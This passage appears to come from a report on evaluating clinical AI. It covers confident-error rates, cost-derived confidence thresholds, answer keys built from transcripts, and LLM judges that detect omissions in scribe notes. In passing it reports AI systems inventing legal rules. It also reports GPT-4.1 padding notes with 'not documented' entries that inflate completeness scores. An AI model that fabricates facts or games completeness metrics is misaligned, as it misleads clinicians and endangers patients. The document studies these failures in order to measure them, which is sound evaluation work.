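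Recalibration can reduce confident errors while leaving few confident answers. *MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) recalibrated the confidence of small medical models and withheld their low-confidence answers. For PubMedBERT, tested on 3,683 exam questions, confident errors on high-severity questions fell from 5.6% to 0.3%, but the share of answers with a confidence of at least 0.7 also fell, from 54.1% to 10.0%. The accuracy of answers above that threshold rose from 57.1% to 81.8%, but the ranking of answers from most to least reliable did not improve. For BioBERT, tested on a second set of 973 questions, the rate of confident errors on high-severity questions fell from 21.7% to zero, and the share of answers at 0.7 or above fell from 48.6% to 0.2%, or about two answers.

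Two other measures in the table help expose this. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5, as for Models B and C, means that confidence does not separate right from wrong at all. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct output, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Model A has the lowest. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends looking beyond ECE, partly because a model can't lower its Brier score the way it can lower its ECE, by reporting its average accuracy. But neither AUROC nor the Brier score depends on τ, so a clinic can't use either to estimate how many confident errors to expect.

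### Deriving the threshold from costs

Many studies set the threshold τ at 0.8 or 0.9, which are convenient round numbers. A clinic that uses confidence to decide which notes to review can base its threshold on that decision.

Let p be the probability that a note is right, H the cost of an error that nobody catches and r the cost of reviewing one note. Leaving the note unreviewed costs (1 − p)H on average. Reviewing it costs r, if the reviewer catches every error. Skipping the review pays when (1 − p)H is below r, which means when p is above 1 − r/H. The threshold is therefore

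τ = 1 − r/H

If a review costs 1 unit and an uncaught error costs H = 50, the threshold τ is 1 − 1/50 = 0.98, so skipping the review is worthwhile only if fewer than one note in 50 is wrong. The threshold is 0.9 for H = 10 and 0.999 for H = 1,000.

The same costs show why Model A's confidence is more useful than Model B's. With r = 1 and H = 10, reviewing none of the 1,000 notes costs 120 × 10 = 1,200 units, and reviewing all of them costs 1,000. With Model A, the clinic can review only the 200 notes at 0.7, which costs 200 units for the reviews and 600 for the 60 remaining errors, or 800 in total. With Model B, the clinic can't get below 1,000. If H is 50, however, Model A's scores don't help either, because none of its notes reach 0.98 and the clinic should review them all.

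The idea is much older than language models. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) traces it to Chow's work on when a classifier should reject a case and to Elkan's on errors with unequal penalties. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a similar rule for AI tests, whose instructions would include a confidence target and a matching penalty for wrong answers. For a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, a right answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing at 90% confidence then has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above the target.

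Different errors can justify different thresholds. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) derives separate thresholds for misses and false alarms, because a miss may be far worse. In a clinical note, if leaving out an allergy is as bad as having to do 1,000 reviews, and leaving out a follow-up date is as bad as having to do 20, the threshold is 0.999 for the allergy and 0.95 for the date.

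Reviewers also miss things. Lonkar's version of the rule accounts for this by subtracting from the threshold the probability that a reviewed item is still wrong. With r = 1, H = 50 and a remaining error probability of 0.01, τ falls from 0.98 to 0.97. This assumes that the remaining probability is the same however doubtful the item was before review. It may be more realistic to assume that a reviewer catches a fixed share d of the errors, which makes the threshold 1 − r/(dH). A reviewer who catches half of them gives τ = 0.96, and one who catches a tenth gives τ = 0.8. The second threshold is lower because such a review catches so few errors that it is often not worth doing, not because the notes are safe to sign. This may well be true of looking for omissions from memory.

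All of this treats the confidence score as a real probability, so calibration still matters. In the easier condition of Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was 98.5. With r = 1 and H = 50, a user who trusted that figure would skip the review. But 17.1% of the answers were wrong, so skipping review would lead to an average harm of about 8.5 units per answer, compared with 1 unit for the review. A clinic should therefore check how often the model is right when its confidence is near the threshold before relying on it.

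Choosing H is the hardest part because people will disagree about how many minutes of a doctor's time a missing allergy is worth. Lonkar argues that no single threshold suits every field, and that an organisation should not relax its threshold after seeing the test errors. A clinic that is unsure about H can report the HCER at several thresholds.

### The rate in published studies

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, use the name "High-Confidence Error Rate" and the same formula. In early 2026 they gave 60 short cases on Indian contract law to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Meta AI and Perplexity, and asked for a verdict, the legal authority and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. They counted a wrong verdict as a high-confidence error if its confidence rating was 9 or 10.

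| System | Wrong verdicts | High-confidence errors | HCER | Confident share of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta AI | 19 of 60 | 19 | 31.7% | 100% |
| Perplexity | 14 of 60 | 9 | 15.0% | 64% |
| ChatGPT | 7 of 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 57% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's counts and does not appear in the paper. It matters because the abstract describes the HCER as the "percentage of incorrect verdicts delivered with dangerous certainty", which many readers would take to mean the share of wrong verdicts that were confident. That share is 100% for Meta AI, but the HCER formula instead divides by all 60 cases.

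All three systems did worst on the ten cases about a 2018 amendment that made it easier to get a court to enforce a contract. In one, a buyer hired someone else to do what the seller had failed to do, without giving the seller notice. The law requires at least 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity made up a "7-day cure period".

The prompt probably raised the confidence scores by telling each system to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict. Yet the researchers also wanted the systems to notice that courts had not settled whether the amendment applied to older contracts. Hedging would have reflected the law more accurately but gone against the instruction to be definitive. John and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the HCER as a result for this task, not a fixed trait of the model. With only 60 cases, the rates are also imprecise.

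Tahermazandarani and colleagues use the same formula with τ = 0.8 and call the result the Unsafe Confident Error Rate (UCER). On their 500 medical exam questions, UCER ranged from 3.4% for GPT-5 to 49.8% for Mistral-7B, with GPT-4o at 18.0%. The overall error rates of GPT-5 and GPT-4o were much closer, at 17.2% and 21.6%. Their UCERs differed mainly because about 20% of GPT-5's errors were confident, compared with about 83% of GPT-4o's. Almost all of Mistral-7B's errors were confident.

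The researchers then added warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. They conclude that the warnings had no meaningful effect on confidence, and GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 0.909 to 0.895 under the strongest one. But its UCER fell from 18.0% to 13.0%, a change that matters to someone using a cutoff and that the average doesn't show. Some of this drop came from slightly better accuracy, but small changes in confidence near the threshold probably explain most of it.

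In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which was then the only right answer.

| With the correct option removed | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose "insufficient information" | 19.2% | 38.2% |
| Wrong answers | 80.8% | 61.8% |
| Average confidence | 0.691 | 0.863 |
| ECE | 0.600 | 0.486 |
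| UCER at τ = 0.8 | 18.6% | 42.8% |

GPT-5 has the worse ECE but the better UCER. Which model is better depends on how people use the answers. If someone checks every answer with a confidence below 0.8, GPT-5 is much safer, because only 18.6% of its answers are both wrong and unchecked. If nobody checks any answers, GPT-4o is better, because it gives fewer wrong ones. GPT-5 got most of the test wrong, which the UCER alone does not show.

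GPT-5's ECE may also be partly an artefact. If its confidence had been too high in every bin, the ECE would equal its average confidence minus its accuracy, which is 0.499. The actual ECE is 0.600, so its confidence was too low in some bins. One plausible reason is that GPT-5 sometimes chose "insufficient information" and gave a low confidence to express its doubt about the question. Because the choice was correct, the low confidence would raise the ECE.

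The LLaMA-3 row in the same experiment can't be right as printed. It lists 79.8% of answers as wrong but 82.8% as wrong and confident. It also lists 15.6% as "insufficient information", which leaves 4.6% of answers in neither group. Perhaps these replies matched none of the options, and the researchers counted them in one column but not the other. It is best not to quote the row until someone corrects it.

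The threshold is also slightly ambiguous, because the formula includes answers with a confidence of exactly 0.8, while the text describes unsafe answers as those with a confidence greater than 0.8. The two versions could give very different rates for a model that often reports exactly 0.8.

### Adding clinical severity

The formula gives every error the same weight, so some researchers count only the confident errors that could hurt someone. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call these "dangerous overconfidence" in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, for which a radiologist had labelled the options that could lead to harm. They counted wrong answers where the model chose one of these options with a confidence of at least 0.80. Confidence here measures how consistently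 the model picks the same option when asked repeatedly, so 0.80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right.

The rate of dangerous overconfidence averaged 8.0% when the models received no extra material. It fell to 1.6% when they also received a short clinical explanation written by someone who knew the answer, which is more help than any real system would get. High-risk errors of any confidence fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. The explanations prevented most high-risk errors, but the share of those errors that were confident fell only slightly, from about 67% to about 62%.

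This rate can rise even when accuracy improves. When the models received results from a multi-step search instead of a simple one, their accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.1%, but dangerous overconfidence also rose, from 5.7% to 8.0%.

Hossain and colleagues define a "harmful overconfident error" in much the same way, as a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 on a high-severity question, but their severity labels are much cruder. Software assigns the labels by keyword, so a question can count as high-severity because it contains the word "acute" or a drug name ending in "-olol". They also propose a Clinical Uncertainty Score, which is ECE with each bin's gap multiplied by a severity weight. The score correlates strongly with the rate of harmful overconfident errors (0.88), but this is partly because both use the same severity weights. Like ECE, it also penalises a model for being too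 cautious.

The published names are not a reliable guide to what a study measured:

| Name | Study | Confidence needed | Errors counted | Divided by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-Confidence Error Rate | John and colleagues | 9 or 10 out of 10 | Wrong verdicts | All cases |
| Unsafe Confident Error Rate | Tahermazandarani and colleagues | 0.8 | Wrong options | All questions |
| Confident error rate | *Lev-3B* | 0.9 | Wrong labels | Predictions at 0.9 or above |
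| Confident-wrong rate | Sánchez | None | Wrong answers given before the search budget ran out | All scored answers |
| Dangerous overconfidence | Wind and colleagues | 0.80 | Wrong and risky options | All questions |

Sánchez's "confident-wrong" column is the most likely to mislead, because it includes wrong answers that the model rated as doubtful. For Fable 5 in the easier condition, that column shows 10.6%, while the HCER at τ = 0.9 is 4.1%.

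For clinical notes, a separate count of critical errors is better than a weighted score. Lonkar proves that any weighted average can rank one system above another that does better on the most important item. Suppose a note gets 19 minor items right and leaves out the penicillin allergy. It scores 95% if all items count equally and 79% if the allergy counts five times as much as each other item. Neither the next doctor nor the clinic can tell from either score that the missing item is the allergy.

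## How to decide what a document should have contained

For the woman with the cough, the penicillin allergy is clearly needed content, but people could disagree about almost everything else she said. There are three common standards:

- The source standard requires everything that the consultation established.
- The clinician standard requires what a competent clinician would record.
- The rule standard requires whatever a guideline or template lists.

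### One consultation, three counts

Suppose the woman also mentioned that she took paracetamol that morning, that her son had the same cough the week before, that she has been off work since Monday, and that she had trouble parking. The silent note omits all of this. The clinic's template has fields for the reason for the visit, allergies, smoking status, examination, prescription and follow-up, but nobody asked whether she smokes.

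| Missing from the note | Source standard | Clinician standard | Rule standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaction to penicillin | Omission | Omission | Omission |
| Paracetamol that morning | Omission | Omission | Not needed |
| Son's cough | Omission | Omission | Not needed |
| Off work since Monday | Omission | Not needed | Not needed |
| Trouble parking | Omission | Not needed | Not needed |
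| Smoking status | Never established | Never established | Empty field, but not an omission |
| Omissions | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The clinician column is one person's opinion, and a colleague might add the days off work or drop the son's cough. Smoking status was missing from the consultation, so its absence from the note should not count as the scribe's error. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) has a similar rule that physicians rating AI notes should give a high rating to a complete record of the dialogue, even if the dialogue failed to bring out something relevant.

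The silent note is in error under all three standards, but a note that left out only the days off work would be in error only under the source standard. If every small gap counts as an error, nearly every note is in error, and the HCER measures little more than how many notes have a confidence at or above τ.

Fox and colleagues measured how much the standard matters in their census of scribe notes. They had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 possible errors of all kinds from 115 notes under two instructions. Under the strict instruction, the model was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to. Under the lenient one, it was to keep the error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record. The model confirmed 9.3% of the possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one confirmed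 error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%, and the number of confirmed omissions, calculated from the published shares, rose from about 27 to about 288.

Most of the rejected omissions were matters of judgement. A model re-read 40 of those that the full strict panel had rejected. In 17 cases the missing fact was not important enough, and in nine a note of that kind did not need it. In another ten, the fact appeared somewhere else in the note. (Whoever writes the list should decide beforehand whether that is good enough. A doctor looking for allergies may not read the sentence in the plan that explains why the patient got doxycycline.)

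Clinicians can disagree about what a document should have contained, so asking them does not settle the question. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Rules leave less room for argument. NICE's *Drug allergy*, a guideline for health services in England, covers the allergy status missing from the note. *Recording Allergies*, from Dental Referrals, quotes the guideline as allowing three entries for a patient's status: "drug allergy", "none known" and "unable to ascertain". If there is an allergy, the record must also give at least the drug's name and the signs, symptoms and severity of the reaction. A note that said only "allergic to penicillin" would therefore be incomplete, because it would leave out the hives and swollen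 lips. NICE also expects referral and discharge letters to include the updated status after a new diagnosis, so several documents may need to contain the same fact.

Rules cover only what their writers anticipated. For example, a template with an allergy field does not ensure that the note includes a warning to come back if the patient becomes breathless. A clinic will probably want rules for the items that every note needs and a list specific to each consultation for the rest.

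### Why a clinician's note is a poor answer key

One shortcut is to skip the list and compare the scribe's note with one that a clinician wrote. Two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, make this easy because they include reference notes. PriMock57 has British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and ACI-Bench has simulated American visits.

In a study of LLM judges (language models that check another model's output), Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 of these reference notes with the transcripts. In every note, the model found at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change the patient's understanding or management.

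| Material discrepancies | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing fact | 310 | 185 |
| Wrong fact | 139 | 57 |
| Unsupported statement | 60 | 42 |
| Doubt turned into certainty | 57 | 36 |
| Total | 566 | 320 |
| Average per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |

In one example, the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note gave a definite diagnosis.

The 100% figure deserves some caution because a single model did the audit under a strict rubric, the PriMock57 notes are short by design, and the researchers sell evaluation tools. The clinician probably left out some of the missing facts for good reason. But even if half the discrepancies were matters of taste, the answer key would still have about five errors per note in one collection and between three and four in the other.

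An incomplete key can reward the error it should catch. Suppose the doctor's own note on the woman with the cough left out the allergy. A scribe's note that also left it out would match perfectly, while one that recorded the allergy would appear to have added something.

A similar effect shows up in Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*. They had a small model, Gemma 3 4B, revise its notes on synthetic consultations until an LLM judge accepted them or the attempts ran out. Among the 183 notes that went through revision, the judge's completeness score rose in 176, but similarity to the wording of the reference note fell in 165. The reference notes themselves had an average completeness of only 82.5%. A researcher who measured only similarity would have concluded that the revisions made the notes worse. (They may have been worse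 in some ways, since a note can also be too long.)

Similarity scores also change little when a note has serious faults. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), who work for the scribe company Suki AI, planted 11 defects in ACI-Bench reference notes, and the scores changed by at most 0.037. They prefer criteria drawn from clinicians' complaints to checklists by expert committees. LLM judges found most of the planted defects when the complaints were turned into specific questions. With each complaint posed as one broad question, the judges found all the defects but also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes. The broad wording probably explains many of those flags, but some may have been correct, given what Fox and colleagues found in the same collection.

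### Building the list from the transcript

Fox and colleagues instead built the answer key from the transcript, in four steps.

1. **Extract the facts.** A model reads the transcript, without seeing any note, and lists the facts that a complete note must include. Each item has one fact and a supporting quotation of at most 25 words. If the patient was unclear, the item has to stay unclear.
2. **Audit the list.** Three further model calls check it. One looks for items that the transcript does not support, one for trivia and for important facts that are missing, and one for anything that could only have come from outside the transcript. The list gets one revision, and the researchers drop it if serious problems remain.
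3. **Separate core from contextual facts.** A fact is core if a competent clinician would consider the note deficient without it. Only core facts count towards completeness.
4. **Grade severity.** Two models from different companies grade how much it would matter if the note got the item wrong. If they disagree, the lower grade stands.

The audit was necessary. With the first version of the instructions, the researchers had to drop the lists for 19 of the 57 PriMock57 consultations, partly because the model had confidently listed facts based on garbled audio. After several corrections, they dropped four.

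They also tested the extraction on consultations they had written themselves, for which they already had lists. The model recovered 646 of 650 facts (99.4%), but its lists were much longer, averaging 42.4 required facts compared with 24.1 on the human lists. A note judged against the longer list would appear to have more omissions without being any worse. The third step reduced the averages to between 24.8 and 32.6, depending on the collection. In effect, this step moves the list from the source standard towards the clinician standard, with a model making the judgments instead of a clinician. The model also found 13 core facts missing from the human lists.

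Even so, Fox and colleagues describe their standard as stricter than adequate clinical documentation, because a good short note can leave out things the patient said. An omission rate based on such a list therefore doesn't measure how many notes are substandard.

### Agreeing on what is serious

The severity grades are critical, supporting and peripheral. Graders reach them through three tests, in order:

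- An error is critical if the next clinician would plausibly do something different because of it.
- It is also critical if it removes a safety net or creates a risk for later.
- It is supporting if it materially weakens the note as a record, and otherwise peripheral.

A grader torn between two grades takes the lower one. The missing penicillin allergy is critical under the safety test. The son's cough is probably supporting, and the parking is peripheral. The paracetamol is harder to grade because it can hide a fever, so one grader might call it critical and another supporting.

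Fox and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If pₒ is the share of items that get the same grade from both graders, and pₑ is the share that would match if each grader kept their usual mix of grades but assigned them at random, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Without a written rubric, two successive models from one family gave the same grade to 66% of 171 items, but their kappa was only 0.177. These figures imply a pₑ of about 0.59, meaning that chance alone would have produced matching grades on 59% of the items. The disagreement was also lopsided. Of 52 items that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

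With the rubric, kappa was 0.662, but this is not directly comparable to the earlier 0.177 because it comes from two models of different families and a different set of 683 items. In a design closer to the original test, kappa with the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56, which is probably a fairer comparison and still a large improvement.

Agreement doesn't show that the grades are right, and the rubric also made them harsher. One model family graded 64% of 472 items as critical with the rubric and 51% without it. Two clinicians, one of them an author, later applied the rubric to 32 errors from the scribe census. They gave 25 of them the same grade as the models did and were never more than one grade away, but one clinician tended to grade higher than the models and the other lower.

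### MED-OMIT and the weight of a fact

An earlier paper, *Consultation Checklists* (2022), describes drawing the list of facts from the audio recording of the consultation. Clinicians then mark each fact as present if the note reports it in full, and absent otherwise.

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) automated the process with GPT-4 (version 0613). The model lists the facts in a conversation and checks which ones a summary leaves out. It also lists up to ten possible diagnoses and rates how much each fact matters to them. The penalty is 1 point for omitting a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for any other.

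A fact can also matter more because few or no other facts indicate the same thing. If a group S of facts all point to the same underlying process, each fact gets a uniqueness score of 1/|S|. Fever, headache and chills could all point to inflammation, so each would score 1/3, because a doctor could still suspect inflammation if one were missing. A fact alone in its group scores 1. The penalty for omitting a fact is its importance score or its uniqueness score, whichever is higher, and the summary's total penalty is the sum over all omitted facts.

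In one example, a 49-year-old woman with heart failure complains of tiredness and dizziness. The summary leaves out her low haemoglobin (1 point), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the fact that she is not short of breath (0.1 each), for a total of 1.8 points. The trip could matter much more if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, so no fixed list of important facts would work for every patient. The 0.1 for leaving out that she is not short of breath seems low for someone with heart failure.

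Three doctors checked 330 facts and agreed with GPT-4 on 80.0% of its decisions about whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of its importance ratings. They saw GPT-4's importance ratings before giving their own, which may have raised their agreement on importance.

A bigger problem for clinical notes is that MED-OMIT rates a fact's importance by its relevance to the diagnosis. A penicillin allergy does not help explain a cough, so the penalty for omitting it could be as low as 0.1. The rubric that Fox and colleagues use avoids this problem because its tests concern the next clinician's actions and the patient's safety.

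### One dangerous gap in a high score

MED-OMIT's total has the same weakness as a percentage score, because small items can make up for a large one. Ten omissions at 0.1 each add as much to the total as one critical omission.

The acceptance rule that Fatehi and colleagues used has this problem. A note passes if it covers at least 90% of the listed facts and meets three other conditions, one of which is that it contains no critical invented statements. No condition rules out critical omissions, so a note with 19 of 20 facts can pass even if the missing fact is the allergy. Their completeness checker also sorts facts into symptoms, findings, diagnoses, medications, procedures and vital signs. It has no category for allergies, so an allergy might not be listed at all.

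Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, propose that a safety-critical omission should cap the score. With a cap of 50%, for example, a note that covers 19 of 20 facts would score 95% if the missing fact is minor and 50% if it is critical. Their related paper, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), has a similar rule in its five-point completeness scale, where an answer must cover every critical component to score 3 or more. The rubric also flags safety-critical errors separately, so they stay visible whatever the overall score. Nobody has yet tested whether raters can apply this rubric consistently.

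Jiang and colleagues base the cap partly on *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026). Ismail and colleagues gave GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five difficult clinical scenarios. The models met 80–90% of the trivial criteria but only 32.4–41.7% of the critical ones. The researchers call this an inversion of clinical priority, but their data don't fully support that claim. There were only ten trivial criteria, and the models did about as badly on medium-weight criteria (23.8–45.5%) as on critical ones. The researchers also kept only scenarios on which the models scored poorly, and they tested clinical reasoning rather than notes.

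The case for a cap doesn't depend on that result, because the arithmetic is the same however often models miss critical items. The HCER in effect uses the strictest possible cap, since a single critical omission makes the whole note an error. But if graders call too many facts critical, nearly every note fails, and the verdict no longer separates dangerous notes from ordinary ones.

### When "not documented" helps

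A model can also raise its completeness score without recording any more facts about the patient. If the score is the share of template fields with an entry, the note that omits allergies and smoking status has four of six. Adding "Allergies: not documented" and "Smoking status: not documented" raises the score to 100%.

Fatehi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, wrote an average of 3.44 such entries per note, while their small model wrote none. GPT-4.1 also scored higher on completeness, 98.5% compared with 95.2%, and the researchers attribute part of its lead to these entries. It is unclear how much of the lead they explain. The judge was supposed to count only facts from the dialogue, so the entries should not have affected the score.

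More worryingly, their fact checker always treats "not documented" as a supported statement. If the woman's note said "Allergies: not documented", the checker would accept it even though she had described her reaction to penicillin, and only the completeness check could catch the error.

The same words are useful when the source leaves the question open. A doctor who saw "not asked" under smoking status would know to ask. "Unable to ascertain" would have been the right entry for the patient in the scribe census whose inaudible answer became an aspirin allergy. NICE's rule also requires staff to fill in the allergy status as soon as they have the information, so the entry serves as both a warning that the status is unknown and a reminder to update it.

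"Not documented" is a poor label because it can mean that nobody asked the question, that the answer was inaudible, or that the scribe missed it. A scorer should therefore check each such entry against the transcript. If the transcript has no answer, the entry is correct but should not count as a recorded fact. If the transcript has the answer, the entry should count as an omission.

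## How to find what is missing

A list of needed content is also the best tool so far for detecting omissions. LLM judges usually answer badly when they are given the transcript and the note and asked whether anything is missing.

When the note about the woman with the cough omits allergies, a judge has no sentence about them to examine. It has to identify allergies itself, along with everything else the consultation covered, and check the note for each item. Checking for omissions therefore involves dozens of questions, and a judge that gives a single verdict can skip most of them. In a study by Chen and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, models reviewing answer lists with planted defects caught inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones.

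### Missing lines in poems and code

AbsenceBench, a test by Fu and colleagues, is about the simplest version of the task. Models compare a document with a copy that has parts removed. In each of the 4,302 items, the copy lacks about a tenth of the lines or numbers, which a short program could list perfectly. The best of the 14 models tested in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. F1 combines the share of omissions that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. On code changes, no model scored above 40%.

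The researchers also inserted lines from Harry Potter into poems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored about 99.5% at finding the inserted lines. They scored 73.5%, 30.2% and 32.8% respectively at finding which lines had been removed from poems. The comparison is a little unfair, since a line about Hogwarts stands out in a poem, but the difference in scores is very large. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a concern for clinical notes, where the omission may be a single line.

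Newer models have replaced all of these and may well do better. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can find what is missing from a clinical note, because there the judge has to compare the note with a transcript rather than an intact copy. The transcript uses different words in a different order and includes a lot that doesn't belong in the note.

### One planted error per note

Fox and colleagues tested judges on clinical notes in August 2026. For each consultation, they checked a clean note against a list of facts from the transcript and made flawed copies with one change each. They used 495 of the resulting 500 pairs for the main test. The change removed a fact in 293 of these and added or altered one in the other 202. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

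The judge was a model from OpenAI's GPT family with reasoning switched off. The researchers tried eight designs, one for each combination of three choices. The judge either checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also checked that nothing important was missing. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once, or eight times with the results combined.

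The main measure was how often the judge scored the flawed note below its clean twin, with ties counting as half, so 50% is chance. The eight designs reached 79–94% for added or altered content but only 50–63% for omissions. The design that reached 63% scored the flawed note lower in only 43% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in another 41%, so about 20 points of its result came from ties.

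A clinic has no complete version of a note to compare it with, so its judge has to assess each note by itself. The design that scored 63% flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of those without one, a difference that could be noise. A yes/no design flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of those without one. A clinic using it would re-check about a third of its good notes and still miss more than half of the notes with an omission.

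The origin of the added and altered facts probably explains little of the gap. They all came from an earlier round of construction, which could have made them unusually easy to spot, but the same design still ranked 83% of pairs correctly on a separate set of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians.

The choice of judge model matters more. Fox and colleagues reran two of the designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the gap between commissions and omissions remained (96% and 68% in the better design). But with a single open question, that design flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and only 2.1% of the clean ones. That result is usable, so an open question can work. Some of the improvement may come from reasoning, which the researchers could not switch off for Gemini.

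### Remedies that failed

Fox and colleagues also tested a judge that their own company uses, which was instructed not to treat omissions as errors. When they deleted this instruction, the share of notes with an omission that the judge flagged fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. Replacing it with an instruction to report significant omissions raised the share to 25.6%. The judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes under all three versions, so the new wording caught more omissions without adding false alarms, though the false alarm rate was still high.

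Voting helped even less. Asking the judge eight times instead of once improved its ranking of omission pairs by 3.6 percentage points on average. Asking about completeness as well as accuracy improved the ranking by 5.2 points, but the judge then flagged more notes of both kinds.

The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Its best prompt for checking individual facts gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to choose it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original prompt on 47 new ones. Its best prompt for the open question gained 0.4 points on the new consultations, well within the noise.

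An earlier search with GEPA had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. At first this prompt did no better than the others, probably because the judge ran without reasoning and had only 1,024 tokens for its answer, which left little room to work through a list.

### Listing the facts first

What did help was turning the open question into many closed ones. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this in three steps:

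1. Models list the facts in the transcript and grade their severity, much as the researchers did for their answer key.
2. The judge decides, for each fact, whether the note records it. Facts that seem to be absent get a second look.
3. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For the note that omits the allergy, the list should include the woman's reaction to penicillin, graded as critical. The judge then only has to decide whether the note mentions a penicillin allergy, which is much easier than deciding whether anything is missing.

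The last step matters because a single omission barely changes a percentage score. With about 38 facts on the list, clean notes covered 95.3% of them on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. On held-out data, flagging notes whose coverage fell below a cutoff caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission. Applying the rule about critical facts to the same verdicts caught 20.6%, with the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

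Putting a list of facts in the judge's prompt helped, but asking for a separate verdict on each fact helped more. When asked for one overall score, the judge ranked 57% of omission pairs correctly without the list and 63% with it. With a separate verdict on each fact, it ranked 79% correctly.

The second method uses GEPA's list-then-check prompt in a single call, with reasoning switched on and a limit of 12,000 tokens. The judge gives a score from 0 to 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. The published result is the majority verdict of three runs.

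| | Pipeline | Single call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes with an omission flagged | 72 of 293 (24.6%) | 108 of 293 (36.9%) |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 60 of 151 (39.7%) | 89 of 151 (58.9%) |
| Clean notes flagged | 3 of 112 (2.7%) | 7 of 112 (6.2%) |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes, of which 100 have an omission, and these rates hold. The pipeline would flag about 25 of the 100 and 24 of the other 900, so about half of its flags would be right. The single call would flag 37 of the 100 and 56 of the other 900, so 40% of its flags would be right. The single call finds more omissions, but someone then has to compare the whole note with the transcript to learn what is missing. The pipeline identifies the missing item, such as the penicillin allergy, so they can check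 it directly.

The pipeline also needs a separate check for invented content, because an invented diagnosis doesn't remove any listed fact. The pipeline's coverage score ranked only 66% of commission pairs correctly, compared with 98% for the single call.

These results warrant caution, partly because the pipeline works much like the process that created the test, which may give it an advantage. Fox and colleagues answer that a cruder recipe with different prompts ranked omission pairs about as well. They add that a physician who didn't know which method had produced which output sided with the pipeline on all ten notes where the pipeline and the best open-question judge disagreed. But the physician was a co-author. The same physician re-graded ten facts that the pipeline had treated as critical and at first agreed on only one, although all ten seemed clinically material.

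Listing also may not explain the success of the single call. With the same amount of reasoning, a plain request for a score ranked omission pairs just as well (67% for both). The single call's advantage was that it gave nearly all clean notes exactly 10, which made a simple cutoff possible. Nobody checked whether the plain prompt would also score clean notes this consistently.

### Facts that appear twice

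Both methods miss an omission from one section of the note if the fact appears in another. Suppose the history in the woman's note doesn't mention allergies, but the plan reads "Doxycycline, as allergic to penicillin". The pipeline checks whether the note records a penicillin allergy. Because the plan does, the pipeline doesn't flag the omission from the history.

In 57 of the 293 omission pairs, a full second mention of the fact remained like this. The pipeline flagged none of them. The single call flagged four, or 7.0%, about the same as its false-alarm rate on clean notes. Without these 57 pairs, the detection rates would be 30.5% for the pipeline and 44.1% for the single call.

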